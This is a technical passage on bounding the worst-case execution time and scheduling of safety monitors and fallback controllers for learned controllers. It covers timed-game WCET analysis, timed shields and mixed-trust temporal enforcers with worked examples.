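On a microcontroller with 128 KiB of memory, the analysis took at most 26 milliseconds per program. No bound was below the measured time, but the bounds ranged from 1.89 to 4,446 times that time. The highest ratio was for a bubble sort that took 0.14 seconds and received a bound of about ten minutes. The compiler had turned it into three nested loops with jumps from the innermost to the outermost, and the timing schema assumed the worst case at every level. Seidler and colleagues recommend that compilers for such controllers avoid this pattern.

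A matrix program, closer to what a monitor does, took 12 milliseconds when measured, but static analysis gave a bound of 135 milliseconds. If a controller had 20 milliseconds to spare, this bound would rule the program out, even though every measured run would have finished in time.

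## Computing the bound as a timed game

Static analysis models the cache, the pipeline and the program's paths separately, then combines the results in a linear program. A model checker can instead explore every state that the program and processor can reach together. *Timed Games for Computing WCET for Pipelined Processors with Caches* (Cassez, 2011) sets this up as a game in which an opponent chooses the program's inputs to make it run as long as possible. A second game, with the learned controller as the opponent, gives the longest acceptable delay before a takeover.

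### Clocks, locations and players

A *timed automaton* is a diagram of locations connected by arrows, together with clocks that all run at the same speed. An arrow can carry a condition on the clocks and can reset some of them to zero. A location can limit how long the automaton stays there.

Suppose an instruction spends exactly 3 cycles in one stage of the pipeline. The automaton for that stage resets a clock $t$ when the instruction arrives, lets it stay only while $t \le 3$, and lets it leave only when $t = 3$. To express an uncertain duration, a model can change the condition for leaving to $t \ge 1$, so that the instruction can leave after any time between 1 and 3 cycles. Larger models combine several automata that exchange signals, so that a pipeline stage can request data from a cache and wait for the answer.

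A *timed game* divides the arrows between two players, and solving it means finding what Player 1 can achieve whatever Player 2 does. UPPAAL is a model checker for timed automata, and UPPAAL-TiGA is its version for timed games. Clocks can take infinitely many values, so these tools search *zones*, which are sets of clock values that satisfy conditions such as $1 < x < 5$.

### The program against its inputs

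Cassez's translator turns a compiled program for the ARM9, a simple processor with a five-stage pipeline, into an automaton that tracks the registers and the stack. All input data start as "unknown", and any calculation that uses an unknown value gives an unknown result. The automaton works out the result of a comparison if all the values in it are known, and otherwise Player 2 chooses the result.

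Loop counters usually have known values, so each loop runs for the right number of iterations and engineers do not have to supply loop bounds. The method cannot bound a loop that ends only when the input data satisfy some condition. It also assumes that the path taken so far determines the address of every memory access. A monitor that uses a sensor reading to look up an entry in a table would violate this assumption.

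A comparison on the ARM9 sets four status bits, which could give Player 2 up to 16 choices. The translator keeps only the results that later instructions use, which leaves four choices for the main comparison in a binary search.

Other automata model the hardware:

| Automaton | What it models |
|---|---|
| Fetch | Reads each instruction through the instruction cache. The pipeline assumes that branches do not jump, so for each jump the automaton also reads the next two instructions and discards them |
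| Decode | Holds an instruction back while it needs a register that an earlier instruction has not yet written |
| Execute | Keeps each instruction for a fixed number of cycles, using the longest time for multiplications |
| Memory | Reads and writes data through the data cache |
| Writeback | Finishes the instruction |
| Caches and main memory | Two FIFO caches share a memory that serves one request at a time |

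UPPAAL-TiGA then calculates the shortest time within which Player 1 can force the last instruction to leave the pipeline, whatever Player 2 chooses.

### Playing through a small monitor

In this example, a monitor has four blocks of code, each filling one cache line. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume the processor finishes executing each block before fetching the next. A fetch takes 1 cycle if the block is in the cache and 10 if it is not.

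| Block | Purpose | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| Compare | Calculates the safety margin and compares it with a threshold | 8 cycles |
| Keep | Copies the learned controller's command | 2 cycles |
| Take over | Calculates the fallback controller's command | 12 cycles |
| Send | Passes the chosen command to the motor | 3 cycles |

If the cache starts empty, every fetch takes 10 cycles. The game is easiest to solve backwards. "Send" takes 13 cycles. After the comparison, 25 cycles remain if "Keep" comes before "Send", and 35 if "Take over" does. The margin depends on a sensor reading, so Player 2 decides the result of the comparison and chooses the takeover. Adding 18 cycles for "Compare" gives 53.

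Player 1 has no decisions to make in this game, because the program and Player 2's choice determine each block. The shortest time Player 1 can force is therefore the longest time the program can take.

Now suppose that nobody knows what the cache contains at the start. To keep the example small, assume that it holds either all four blocks or none of them:

| Starting cache | Keep | Take over |
|---|---|---|
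| Empty | 43 cycles | 53 cycles |
| Holds all four blocks | 16 cycles | 26 cycles |

If Player 2 chooses the starting cache, the answer is still 53 cycles. If Player 1 chooses it, the answer drops to 26, because Player 1 minimizes the time and so starts with the full cache. An engineer with a budget of 40 cycles would then approve a monitor that can take 53.

In general, the solver calculates the left-hand side of

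$$\min_{\sigma_1} \max_{\sigma_2} T(\sigma_1, \sigma_2) \;\le\; \max_{\sigma_1} \max_{\sigma_2} T(\sigma_1, \sigma_2)$$

where $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the players' strategies and $T$ is the resulting execution time. The right-hand side is the model's WCET. The two sides are certain to agree if Player 1's choices cannot affect the time, so everything uncertain has to belong to Player 2. This includes random cache replacement, multiplications of variable length and delays caused by other devices that use the memory. Player 1 must not even be free to hold an instruction back, since on a processor with timing anomalies a small delay can shorten the whole run.

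Cassez's model meets this condition by fixing the hardware's behaviour. Instructions have fixed durations and move to the next stage as soon as they can. The caches start empty unless the user chooses other contents. The result therefore covers every input but only one initial cache state, which is a serious restriction for a monitor that shares its cache with other tasks.

Although one player has no real choices, the game guards against a flaw in the hardware model. If two automata wait for each other forever, the run stops before the program ends. *Timed Games for Computing Worst-Case Execution-Times* points out that a search for the longest run can miss this and report a bound that is too low. In the game, Player 1 has to force the program to finish, so if a run blocks, Player 1 loses and the tool gives no bound.

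### Results on the ARM9

Cassez tested the method on 14 cases from Mälardalen University's standard WCET benchmarks, including one program with two different inputs, and compared it with METAMOC, an earlier tool that also models processors as timed automata. That tool, described by Dalsgaard, Olesen and colleagues in *METAMOC*, first estimates the values that registers can hold, then adds these estimates to an UPPAAL model of the program. According to Cassez, METAMOC needs loop bounds from the user and cannot handle jumps to addresses held in registers.

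| Program | Player 2's choices on one path, at most | Cassez's analysis | METAMOC's analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | 0 | 119 s | out of memory |
| Image transform (jfdcint) | 0 | 7 s | 16 min 46 s |
| Image transform (fdct) | 0 | 3 s | 41 min 22 s |
| Binary search | 5 | 0.5 s | 0.5 s |
| Counting values in a matrix | 100 | 100 s | 4 s |
| Insertion sort | 675 | 9 s | 2 s |
| Search in a nested array | 625 | 12 s | 7 s |

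Cassez used a laptop with 2 GB of memory, while the METAMOC results came from a faster computer with 32 GB. The tools also assumed different cache replacement policies, so their WCET figures are not comparable.

The large gains are all on programs with a single path. On matrix multiplication and jfdcint, much of the improvement comes from ignoring calculations that affect neither a branch nor a memory address. For 394 of the 454 instructions in jfdcint, only the timing in the pipeline mattered. The user had to list these instructions by hand, and a program then checked that removing their effects did not change the timing.

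METAMOC was faster on three of the four programs whose path depends on the input. A monitor that checks sensor readings against limits also has this kind of path. METAMOC could also analyse more of the benchmark set, 21 programs in all.

Cassez's translator did not support floating-point arithmetic. To use it for the pendulum monitor, engineers would have to calculate $x^T P x$ with scaled integers and show that the rounding errors do not affect safety.

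### Changing the processor's speed

Many processors lower their clock speed to save power, and a timed automaton can model this with one extra component. Cassez let the processor start at a quarter speed and switch to full speed at a fixed time, then looked for the latest switching time that left the WCET unchanged.

One small program with two nested loops could run slowly for 176 of its 792 cycles, or 22%. The binary search could do so for 8% of its time, and every other program for less than 5%. The processor can run slowly at first because the cache is empty, which leaves it waiting for memory much of the time.

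The speed switch in this experiment happens at a known time. If power management can change the speed at any moment, the model must give that choice to Player 2. Otherwise the solver would choose the switch time that gives the earliest finish.

### Replacing the game with a plain search

In *Timing Analysis of Binary Programs with UPPAAL* (2013), Cassez and Béchennec computed the bound without a game. They added a clock that starts at zero and never resets, and had UPPAAL find its largest possible value when the program ends. UPPAAL maximizes over every open choice, so the modeller can't assign a hardware choice to the wrong player by mistake. Multiplications could also take any time within a range instead of a fixed duration.

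They also automated the removal of irrelevant calculations through *program slicing*. A slice contains the instructions that can affect chosen values at chosen points in a program. The method works as follows:

1. Mark every conditional instruction and every instruction that reads or writes memory.
2. Trace backwards to find all the instructions that influence them.
3. Keep the effects of these instructions, and let all the others pass through the pipeline without changing any data.

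In a small program that calculates a Fibonacci number, the slice contains 13 of the 41 instructions. It keeps the loop counter but drops the Fibonacci number, because that number does not affect the timing.

The team also used slicing to reconstruct the program's control-flow graph. When they reached a jump whose target was in a register, they extracted the few instructions that set the register, simulated them to find the target, and continued from there. Neither this reconstruction nor the slicing is guaranteed to finish, but both finished for all the programs they tried.

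### Comparison with a real board

The official documentation mostly gives examples of the pipeline's timing, which were not enough to build a full model. Cassez and Béchennec therefore wrote test programs to measure how long particular sequences of instructions, cache accesses and memory accesses take on their ARM board. They compiled nine benchmark programs at three optimisation levels and compared the calculated WCET of each version with its measured time on the board.

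| Kind of program | Calculated WCET above measurement by |
|---|---|
| One path, fixed instruction times | 0.4–3.8% |
| One path, with multiplications of variable length | 0.1–8.6% |
| Several paths | 0.4–4.6% |

All 27 calculated values were above the measured ones, by much smaller margins than many of the static bounds in the previous section. Part of each difference may come from measurements that fell below the true worst case. The largest difference, 8.6%, was for a program with multiplications whose duration varies, and the test inputs never made these take their longest time. For programs with several paths, the team chose inputs that should cause the slowest run but could not prove that they did.

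The hardware model could still be wrong despite the good agreement. The team measured its timings on the same board it used for the comparison, so a rare delay that none of its programs triggered would be missing from both sets of measurements. The models also use priorities between automata to make the hardware's behaviour deterministic. According to the 2010 version of Cassez's work, UPPAAL cannot check such models for blocked runs, so the comparison with the board matters more.

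### Too many states

Insertion sort has only 91 lines of C code, but UPPAAL explored 24 million states over ten minutes to find that its slowest run took 3,133 cycles. Compiling the same code with stronger optimisation reduced this to fewer than 400,000 states and 12 seconds. Every comparison with unknown data can double the number of paths, and uncertain durations add more states. Matrix multiplication has a single path but needed up to 10.5 million states because its multiplications vary in duration.

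Many of these states are redundant. If two runs reach the same point with the program and hardware in the same condition, only the later one can become the slowest run. Cassez and Béchennec note that UPPAAL could not discard the earlier one.

*Timed Automata for Modelling Caches and Pipelines* (Cassez and González de Aledo Marugán, 2015) reports similar redundancy in caches. In its example, two branches take 35 and 33 cycles and leave different instructions in the cache. If the later code uses none of these instructions, the model checker can ignore the faster branch. For a loop with ten possible branches, a simplified cache model reduced the search from 7,283 states to 588 and gave the same WCET of 396 cycles.

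They proposed to find such simplified models automatically. The analysis starts by allowing every cache access to be either a hit or a miss and finds the slowest run. It then checks whether a real cache could produce that sequence of hits and misses from any starting contents. If so, the run gives the WCET. If not, the analysis rules out all sequences that are impossible for the same reason and tries again. The method would remove the need to assume an initially empty cache, but they were still implementing it when they published the paper.

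In *WUPPAAL*, Cassez, Gonzalez de Aledo and Jensen describe a later tool that leaves most of the program's calculations to a separate processor emulator. They analysed five small programs in under five seconds each, but they ignored the data cache and did not compare their results with measured times. Model checking can give very tight bounds for a short monitor on a simple chip, but none of these tests show that it would work for a large safety filter.

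### The learned controller as the opponent

In the second kind of game, Player 1 is the safety system, and Player 2 controls both the environment and the learned controller. If Player 1 can always keep the machine safe, the result holds however badly the learned controller behaves.

*It's Time to Play Safe* (Bloem, Jensen and colleagues, 2020) uses such games to build *timed shields*. A shield is a program that checks a controller's commands and replaces any that could lead to a violation of the safety rules, so it serves as both the monitor and the fallback controller. Engineers write the safety rules as a timed automaton, and UPPAAL-TiGA computes which commands are safe in each state. The shield must not intervene while the controller behaves correctly, unless waiting any longer would make safety impossible to guarantee.

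Bloem and colleagues illustrate this with a light that must go off at most 5 time units after it comes on. The shield does not intervene for the first 5 time units. If the light is still on then, the shield switches it off, because it cannot determine whether the controller was about to do so.

They also tested the method on simulated lines of cars in which a learned controller drives every car except the leader. Without a shield, 703 of 1,000 runs with two cars and 983 of 1,000 runs with ten cars ended in a crash. With the shield, there were no crashes. The average reward, a measure of driving performance, rose from 170 to 608 with ten cars, mainly because the runs no longer ended early, but fell from 1,070 to 685 with four.

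The shield in this game needs no time to compute and its command takes effect at once, so it can wait until the last possible moment to act. A real shield that started computing at that moment would act too late.

### Finding the largest delay at which the fallback still wins

*Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) adds delay to a game that proceeds in fixed time steps. The shield receives the state from $\delta$ steps ago and has to choose a command that is safe for every state the machine could have reached since then. For each state, the paper calculates the largest delay, up to a chosen limit, at which the shield can still guarantee safety.

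The algorithm solves the game first with no delay, then with a delay of one step, then two, and so on. If the shield loses from a state at one delay, it also loses from that state at every longer delay, so the algorithm can remove the state before the next round. Removing states early matters because the shield must store every command that has not yet taken effect, and the worst-case work grows exponentially with the delay.

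The team tested the shields in CARLA, a driving simulator. In one scenario, two cars approach a crossing. The model represents each car's position in steps of 2 metres and its speed in steps of 1 m/s, which gives about 1.1 million states. Calculating the shield took 13 seconds for a delay of one time step, 48 for two and 167 for three. The shields prevented every collision. In a second scenario, with pedestrians, the rounding of positions and speeds sometimes led to states in which the shield had no safe command, although no violation followed.

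Each time step lasted half a second, which is far too coarse for most takeovers. The braking car from earlier can tolerate a delay of 55 milliseconds when it is 20 metres from the obstacle. If the model rounded this delay up to half a second, the car would have to start braking more than 30 metres away.

*You May Delay, but Time Will Not* (Larsen and Zimmermann, 2025) uses timed automata to avoid fixed time steps. Player 1 schedules a command, which takes effect after a known delay. In the paper's example, a box moves along a conveyor belt, and a piston has to push it off at the right station. The box spends 8 to 10 seconds at each station. After arriving two stations before the piston, it takes 16 to 20 seconds to reach the piston and 24 to 30 to leave it, so a push scheduled 22 seconds ahead always works. If the box can spend as little as 6 seconds at each station, it may leave the piston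 after 18 seconds or not reach it until 20, so no fixed moment is safe.

No algorithm can solve every timed game in which any number of commands can be waiting at once. If that number is limited, the game can be converted into an ordinary timed game that existing tools can solve, although the time needed may grow doubly exponentially.

### Putting the WCET bound into the second game

Larsen and Zimmermann list computation among the causes of delay but take the length of the delay as given. The WCET bound enters this number through the response time $R$ of the monitor and the fallback controller:

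$$\delta = R + \delta_{\text{sensor}} + \delta_{\text{actuator}}$$

The takeover is safe from a state if the fallback controller still wins the second game with a delay of $\delta$. The learned controller's commands still reach the machine during the delay, so Player 2 must control them. Player 2 must also choose when the computation finishes, at any moment up to the limit. If Player 1 chose that moment, the solver would assume a favorable computing time, as it assumed a favorable cache in the first game.

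For the braking car, sampling, the age of the sensor data and the brakes take up 35 milliseconds. If $R$ is 18 milliseconds, the total is 53 milliseconds, within the 55-millisecond deadline. But a game with 10-millisecond steps has to round this up to 60 milliseconds, so the car loses. With 5-millisecond steps, the delay rounds up to 55 milliseconds and the car wins. The finer model takes more computation to solve because the delay spans 11 steps instead of 6.

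The shield's execution time affects the delay, but it can also depend on the delay the shield is built for. A longer delay may require a larger table of safe commands and a longer list of pending ones, which can make the shield slower. Engineers can avoid this circular dependency by choosing a time budget first. They build the shield for the delay that this budget implies, compile it, and calculate its WCET bound and response time. If the response time exceeds the budget, they start again with a larger budget.

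Passing a single number from one game to the other is safe but can be pessimistic, because the second game applies the monitor's longest response time everywhere, and the monitor may be slow only in states that leave plenty of time. A combined game could track the states of both games at once, but it could be enormous. If each of the 24 million states of the insertion sort could occur with each of the 1.1 million states of the crossing, there would be about 28 trillion combinations.

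No published work appears to join the two games for a learned controller. The closest is by Krafczyk, Riener and Fey, who use model checking to bound the execution time of a conventional temperature controller from its machine code. They model both the processor and the controller's environment, and repeat the analysis under different assumptions about the environment. Their environment model helps calculate the execution time, but a joined game would also have to show that the machine stays safe while the program runs.

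## Scheduling the takeover so that it meets its deadline

The monitor and the fallback controller usually share a processor with other tasks. Their response times therefore depend on both their WCET bounds and the *scheduler*, the part of the operating system that decides which task runs next.

### The response-time equation

Under *fixed-priority scheduling*, engineers rank the tasks once, and the scheduler always runs the highest-ranked task that is ready. A *preemptive* scheduler also interrupts a running task as soon as a higher-ranked one becomes ready. The longest response time $R_i$ of task $i$ is then the smallest solution of

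$$R_i = C_i + \sum_{j \in hp(i)} \left\lceil \frac{R_i}{T_j} \right\rceil C_j$$

Here $C_i$ is task $i$'s WCET bound, $T_j$ is the period of task $j$, and $hp(i)$ is the set of tasks with higher priority than task $i$. The rounded-up fraction is the most times task $j$ can become ready before task $i$ finishes. The equation holds if every task has to finish before its next run begins and no task waits for another to release shared data. In *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance*, Abdi, Mancuso and colleagues (2017) start from this classic equation to analyze computers that restart after a fault.

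Because $R_i$ appears on both sides, engineers solve the equation by repeated substitution. Suppose task 1 needs 8 milliseconds every 20 milliseconds, and the lower-priority task 2 needs 15 every 50. Task 1 never waits, so its response time is 8 milliseconds. For task 2, the first guess is 15 milliseconds. Task 1 runs once in that time, which raises the guess to 23. Task 1 becomes ready again at 20 milliseconds, which adds another 8 and raises the guess to 31. Task 1 is next due at 40 milliseconds, after task 2 has finished, so task 2's response time is 31 milliseconds.

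On the pendulum, the slowest measured runs of the control task's sensing and communication steps add up to about 9.3 microseconds. The higher-priority monitor can interrupt the task once, for about 3.5 microseconds, which gives a response time of about 13 microseconds. This calculation uses observed maxima instead of WCET bounds and leaves out the fallback controller's four multiplications and the write to the motor, which Nesti and colleagues did not time separately. Still, the true response time would have to be hundreds of times longer to fill the 4-millisecond period.

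The pendulum's network does not appear in this calculation because it runs on other virtual processors. If the network shared a processor with the fallback controller and had higher priority, it would block the controller forever if it never finished. Giving the network lower priority prevents this, but the monitor still cannot check a command that the network has not yet produced.

### Logical and temporal enforcers

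*Mixed-Trust Computing for Real-Time Systems* (De Niz, Andersson and colleagues, 2019) uses two separate programs to handle wrong commands and missing commands. A journal version, *Mixed-trust Computing*, appeared in 2025.

The *logical enforcer* checks the learned controller's command. Let $s$ be the machine's state, $\alpha$ the proposed command, and $S(s)$ the commands that keep the machine in the recoverable set until the next period. The logical enforcer passes on

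$$\tilde{\alpha} = \begin{cases} \alpha & \text{if } \alpha \in S(s) \\ \text{some command from } S(s) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The logical enforcer cannot start until it has $\alpha$, so the learned controller can delay it indefinitely. Verifying the enforcer's code and protecting its memory do not prevent this delay.

The *temporal enforcer* starts when a timer expires, $E$ milliseconds after the period begins. If no checked command has arrived by then, it sends a fixed default command, $\alpha_T$. Its only input is whether a checked command has arrived.

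Each period runs as follows:

1. The task reads the state, and the learned controller computes a command.
2. The logical enforcer accepts the command or replaces it.
3. A single call sends the command to the machine and reports that the task has finished, so the temporal enforcer does not have to act in this period.
4. If that call has not come by time $E$, the hypervisor interrupts whatever is running and the temporal enforcer sends the default command.

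The learned controller and the logical enforcer run in a virtual machine with a full operating system. The temporal enforcer runs inside the hypervisor underneath it. The three programs therefore have different protection:

| Program | Can faulty software change its code? | Can faulty software delay it? |
|---|---|---|
| Learned controller | Yes, if the operating system fails | Yes |
| Logical enforcer | No, the hypervisor protects its memory | Yes |
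| Temporal enforcer | No | No |

De Niz and colleagues require exactly one command per period, and it must come from one of the two enforcers. A command that passes the logical enforcer must also be based on a state reading from the same period.

On the pendulum, the monitor does both jobs. It runs on a different virtual processor from the network and does not wait for a new command, so a late network cannot delay it. The design of de Niz and colleagues achieves the same on one processor, where the network and the fallback controller compete for time.

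### A default that is safe in every recoverable state

When the timer expires, the software that reads and interprets the sensors may have crashed along with everything else in the virtual machine. The temporal enforcer therefore chooses its command without knowing the state. The default has to be safe wherever in the recoverable set $C$ the machine happens to be:

$$\alpha_T \in \bigcap_{s \in C} S(s)$$

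For a car driving straight at an obstacle, full braking meets this condition. De Niz and colleagues have a drone hover, which works if the recoverable set leaves the drone enough room to stop. A fixed default also keeps the temporal enforcer short, so its execution time is easier to bound.

Some machines have no such default. The direction in which the pendulum's motor has to push, for example, depends on which way the pole leans. A temporal enforcer would therefore have to read the sensors and evaluate the fallback controller's formula itself. The arithmetic is trivial, but the code that reads the sensors would then need the same verification and protection as the temporal enforcer.

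### Three steps to set the timer

De Niz and colleagues divide each control task into an untrusted part, which contains the learned controller and the logical enforcer, and a trusted part, which contains the temporal enforcer. All trusted parts have higher priority than all untrusted parts. A preemptive scheduler in the virtual machine runs the untrusted parts, while the hypervisor runs the trusted parts without preemption, because code is easier to verify if other code can't interrupt it.

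**Step 1: find the response time of each trusted part.** Without preemption, even the highest-ranked trusted part may have to wait for a lower-ranked one that has just started. Let $K_i$ be the WCET bound of trusted part $i$. Its latest start $w_i$, counted from the moment its timer expires, and its response time $R_i$ are

$$w_i = \max_{j \in lp(i)} K_j + \sum_{j \in hp(i)} \left( \left\lfloor \frac{w_i}{T_j} \right\rfloor + 1 \right) K_j, \qquad R_i = w_i + K_i$$

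where $lp(i)$ contains the tasks ranked below task $i$. The first term is zero if there are none. The equation comes from the analysis of the CAN bus, a network used in cars, where a message cannot be interrupted once its transmission has begun. The full version examines several runs in a row. One run is enough if every task has an untrusted part and the whole set of tasks is schedulable, because the trusted parts must then all finish before any untrusted part can run.

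**Step 2: set the timer.** Subtracting the response time from the deadline gives the latest safe setting:

$$E_i = D_i - R_i$$

In an earlier report, *Mixed-Trust Scheduling*, de Niz and colleagues call this a rule of thumb. The rule gives each learned controller as much time as possible, but setting one task's timer later can lengthen the response times of lower-priority tasks.

**Step 3: check that each untrusted part normally finishes by $E_i$.** Safety does not depend on this step. De Niz, Andersson and colleagues explain in *Toward Precomputation in Real-Time Mixed-Trust Scheduling* (2020) that the check is there so the machine can do its job and a car, for example, does not keep braking because its controller is always late.

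### Two control tasks on one processor

Suppose the braking car runs two control tasks on one processor. Task 1 decides whether to brake, and its deadline is 20 milliseconds, the time left for computing in the car's reaction-time budget. Task 2 is slower and has lower priority.

| | Period and deadline | Untrusted part $C$ | Trusted part $K$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 20 | 8 | 1 |
| Task 2 | 50 | 15 | 2 |

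Task 1's trusted part may have to wait 2 milliseconds for task 2's and then runs for 1 millisecond, so $R_1 = 3$. Task 2's trusted part may have to wait 1 millisecond for task 1's and then runs for 2 milliseconds, so $R_2 = 3$. The timers are therefore $E_1 = 20 - 3 = 17$ and $E_2 = 50 - 3 = 47$.

The third step is harder because a higher-ranked task now causes two kinds of delay, one from each part. How much of this falls within a given time $t$ depends on which part comes first. If the untrusted part of task $j$ becomes ready at the start, the task uses at most

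$$A_j(t) = \left\lceil \frac{t}{T_j} \right\rceil C_j + \left\lceil \frac{t - E_j}{T_j} \right\rceil^{+} K_j$$

of processor time. If the trusted part from the previous period comes first, the limit is

$$B_j(t) = \left\lceil \frac{t - (T_j - E_j)}{T_j} \right\rceil^{+} C_j + \left\lceil \frac{t}{T_j} \right\rceil K_j$$

The plus sign means that negative values count as zero. The untrusted part of task $i$ then finishes within

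$$F_i = C_i + \sum_{j \in lp(i)} \left\lceil \frac{F_i}{T_j} \right\rceil K_j + \sum_{j \in hp(i)} \max\bigl(A_j(F_i),\, B_j(F_i)\bigr)$$

Lower-ranked tasks contribute only their trusted parts, since their untrusted parts cannot interrupt.

For task 1, this gives $F_1 = 8 + 2 = 10$. For task 2, the first guess is again 15. In that time task 1 can use 8 milliseconds in the first pattern and 9 in the second, so the guess rises to 24. Within 24 milliseconds task 1 can use 17 or 18, which raises the guess to 33. The same two values apply at 33, so $F_2 = 15 + 2 \times 8 + 2 \times 1 = 33$.

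The schedule that produces this result begins as task 1's trusted part starts for its previous period:

| Time | What runs |
|---|---|
| 0–1 | Task 1, trusted part |
| 1–3 | Task 2, untrusted part |
| 3–11 | Task 1, untrusted part |
| 11–20 | Task 2, untrusted part |
| 20–21 | Task 1, trusted part |
| 21–23 | Task 2, untrusted part |
| 23–31 | Task 1, untrusted part |
| 31–33 | Task 2, untrusted part, which finishes |

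The analysis must also cover the case where a task's trusted part from the previous period delays its untrusted part. The trusted part adds $K_i$ to the finishing time, but the untrusted part becomes ready 3 milliseconds after the trusted part does, so its response time excludes those 3 milliseconds. This gives $11 - 3 = 8$ milliseconds for task 1 and $35 - 3 = 32$ for task 2, both below the values already found. The untrusted parts therefore respond within 10 and 33 milliseconds, well before their timers expire at 17 and 47.

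Without the trusted parts, the response times were 8 and 31 milliseconds, 2 milliseconds shorter for each task. Task 2's trusted part alone reduces task 1's spare time from 11 milliseconds to 7, because it delays task 1's untrusted part by 2 milliseconds and also makes task 1's timer expire 2 milliseconds earlier.

### If inference never ends

The equation in step 1 does not include the execution time of any untrusted part, so $R_1$ and $R_2$ stay at 3 milliseconds even if a network runs forever. In task 1's worst case, its timer expires at 17 milliseconds, just after task 2's trusted part starts. Task 2's part finishes at 19, and task 1's trusted part sends the braking command by 20. In task 2's worst case, its timer expires at 47, task 1's trusted part runs until 48, and task 2's trusted part sends the default command by 50.

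The guarantee depends on the WCET bounds of the trusted parts. De Niz and colleagues rely on verification instead of putting a run-time limit on these parts. If task 2's trusted part took 3 milliseconds instead of 2, both tasks could be late, with task 1's command arriving at 21 milliseconds and task 2's at 51. The bounds also have to include the switch into the hypervisor and any delay from the caches and memory, which the network may have filled with its own data.

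The virtual machine must also have no access to the timer. The hypervisor starts first when the computer boots and programs its own hardware timer, and the virtual machine gets a separate one. The untrusted scheduler gets the start time of the next period from the hypervisor and starts its tasks then, so they stay aligned with the hypervisor's periods. The timers still expire even if the virtual machine never starts its tasks.

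Finally, the equations assume a single processor core. The team built the system on a Raspberry Pi 3 and left only one of its four cores active. Programs on the other cores could otherwise slow the trusted parts by competing for memory, which the equations don't account for.

### Limiting the network's time and discarding late commands

A network that runs too long cannot keep the temporal enforcers from running, but it can block other learned controllers. If task 1's network never finished, its higher priority would keep task 2's network from ever running. The scheduler in the virtual machine therefore suspends each untrusted part once it has used its allotted time $C_i$, a method called *budget enforcement*. Task 2 then still finishes within 33 milliseconds, because that bound already includes 8 milliseconds for task 1's network and 1 millisecond for its temporal enforcer in every period.

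The virtual machine can't detect when the hypervisor interrupts it, so its scheduler would count time used by a trusted part against the interrupted task's budget. To correct this, the hypervisor logs each interruption, and the scheduler subtracts the time it took.

Budget enforcement is untrusted because it runs in the operating system, which might fail. An operating system crash can stop every learned controller at once, but the temporal enforcers keep running.

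The system can either abort a suspended run or let it continue in the next period. Aborting it requires the trusted part to clean up afterwards, which adds code to verify. De Niz and colleagues let it continue, so its command can arrive late. Suppose task 1's network uses up its 8 milliseconds, resumes at the start of the next period and finishes at 24 milliseconds. Its command is based on a sensor reading the task received at time 0, and a car travelling at 15 m/s has moved 36 centimetres since then. The temporal enforcer has already ordered full braking, and the late command could release the brakes if it reached the car.

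The system therefore discards any command sent after $E$. A small verified program in the virtual machine's scheduler makes this check, and the hypervisor protects the program's memory. Faulty software can stop the program from running, but then no command gets through and the temporal enforcer acts.

### Crash tests and a simulated drone

In the first test, de Niz and colleagues ran two tasks that would exceed their budgets unless stopped. Task 1 had a period of 100 milliseconds. In one period, its untrusted part started at 200.5 milliseconds and used up its 20-millisecond budget at 220.5. No completion signal followed, so its trusted part ran from 280.6 to 288.8, before the next period began at 300.5. In that period, task 2's trusted part interrupted task 1's untrusted part for about 8 milliseconds. Task 1 still received its full budget, so the interruption was correctly excluded from its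 measured execution time.

In the second test, the team crashed the whole operating system in the virtual machine. Two tasks had periods of 1 and 2 seconds and trusted parts lasting 10 milliseconds. The crash happened at about 4.1 seconds, and after it no untrusted part ran again, but both trusted parts kept running once per period.

Task 1's untrusted part last started at 3.17 seconds, and its trusted part first ran and issued a default command at 5.15 seconds, almost two periods later. An untrusted part usually sends its command early in the period, but a temporal enforcer acts near the end. The machine may therefore follow an old command for nearly two periods, even though every period produces a command. A budget that allowed only one period between commands would be too short. The braking car's budget already covers the longer gap, because it includes a full wait for the next sensor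 reading and the full response time.

The team also built a drone controller and tested it on real computers with a simulated drone. A Raspberry Pi sent a speed and direction to the drone's flight controller every 50 milliseconds, and a logical enforcer could keep the drone inside a virtual fence. The temporal enforcer's default was a speed of zero, which makes the drone hover. The takeover prevented drone failures both when the untrusted part was temporarily late and when it failed permanently.

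These tests show that the takeover mechanism works, including after a complete crash. They provide less evidence about the timing guarantee for a learned controller, because none of them ran a neural network and a crashed operating system no longer competes for the cache or memory.

### Which sets of tasks pass

De Niz and colleagues also tested how often the analysis shows that a random set of tasks can meet all its deadlines. They generated 100,000 sets for each configuration. By default, a set had ten tasks that together used 80% of the processor, each task spent a tenth of its time in its trusted part, and the longest possible period was 100 times the shortest.

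The share of task sets that passed began to fall once total processor use exceeded about 20%. By comparison, ordinary preemptive tasks always pass below about 69% if engineers set their priorities by period. The pass rate also fell quickly as the trusted parts grew, and it reached zero at about 115 tasks.

In the default setting, for example, each task uses 8% of the processor, including 0.8% for its trusted part. If the shortest period is 10 milliseconds and the longest is 1 second, the slowest task's trusted part takes 8 milliseconds. That part has priority over every untrusted part and nothing can interrupt it, so it can take up most of the fastest task's period.

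The random task sets overstate this problem because they give slow tasks long trusted parts. A temporal enforcer that sends a fixed command takes about the same time whether its task runs every 10 milliseconds or every second. When presenting the work, de Niz and colleagues noted that engineers keep trusted parts small anyway so that they can verify them. Still, the tests give a reason not to put a long fallback calculation into the trusted part of a slow task.

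The analysis also reserves time for every trusted part in every period, although most of them should run only in emergencies. The 2020 paper uses this idle time to prepare a better response. While the learned controller works normally, the trusted part can check for nearby obstacles or compute an escape route over several periods. If it has done enough of this work when an emergency comes, the car might not need to brake fully. Otherwise, the trusted part sends its usual default, so safety never depends on the preparation. The timer must allow for the longer of two response times, that of the preparation or that of the emergency command.

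De Niz's talk *Mixed-Trust Real-Time Computation* describes a further extension that lets the machine switch to a reduced mode of operation. The analysis has to include the computing needed for the switch and show that the machine stays safe during it.

### Taking over by restarting the computer

Without a hypervisor, an operating system crash can also stop the fallback controller. Abdi and colleagues deal with this by restarting the entire computer from read-only memory and running the fallback controller again before its deadline.

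In this design, the fallback controller runs first in every period and puts its command in the actuator's buffer. The learned controller runs next. The monitor runs last and replaces the buffered command only if the learned controller's command is safe. If the learned controller never finishes, the fallback controller's command stays in place. The system therefore needs a restart only when something stops the fallback controller.

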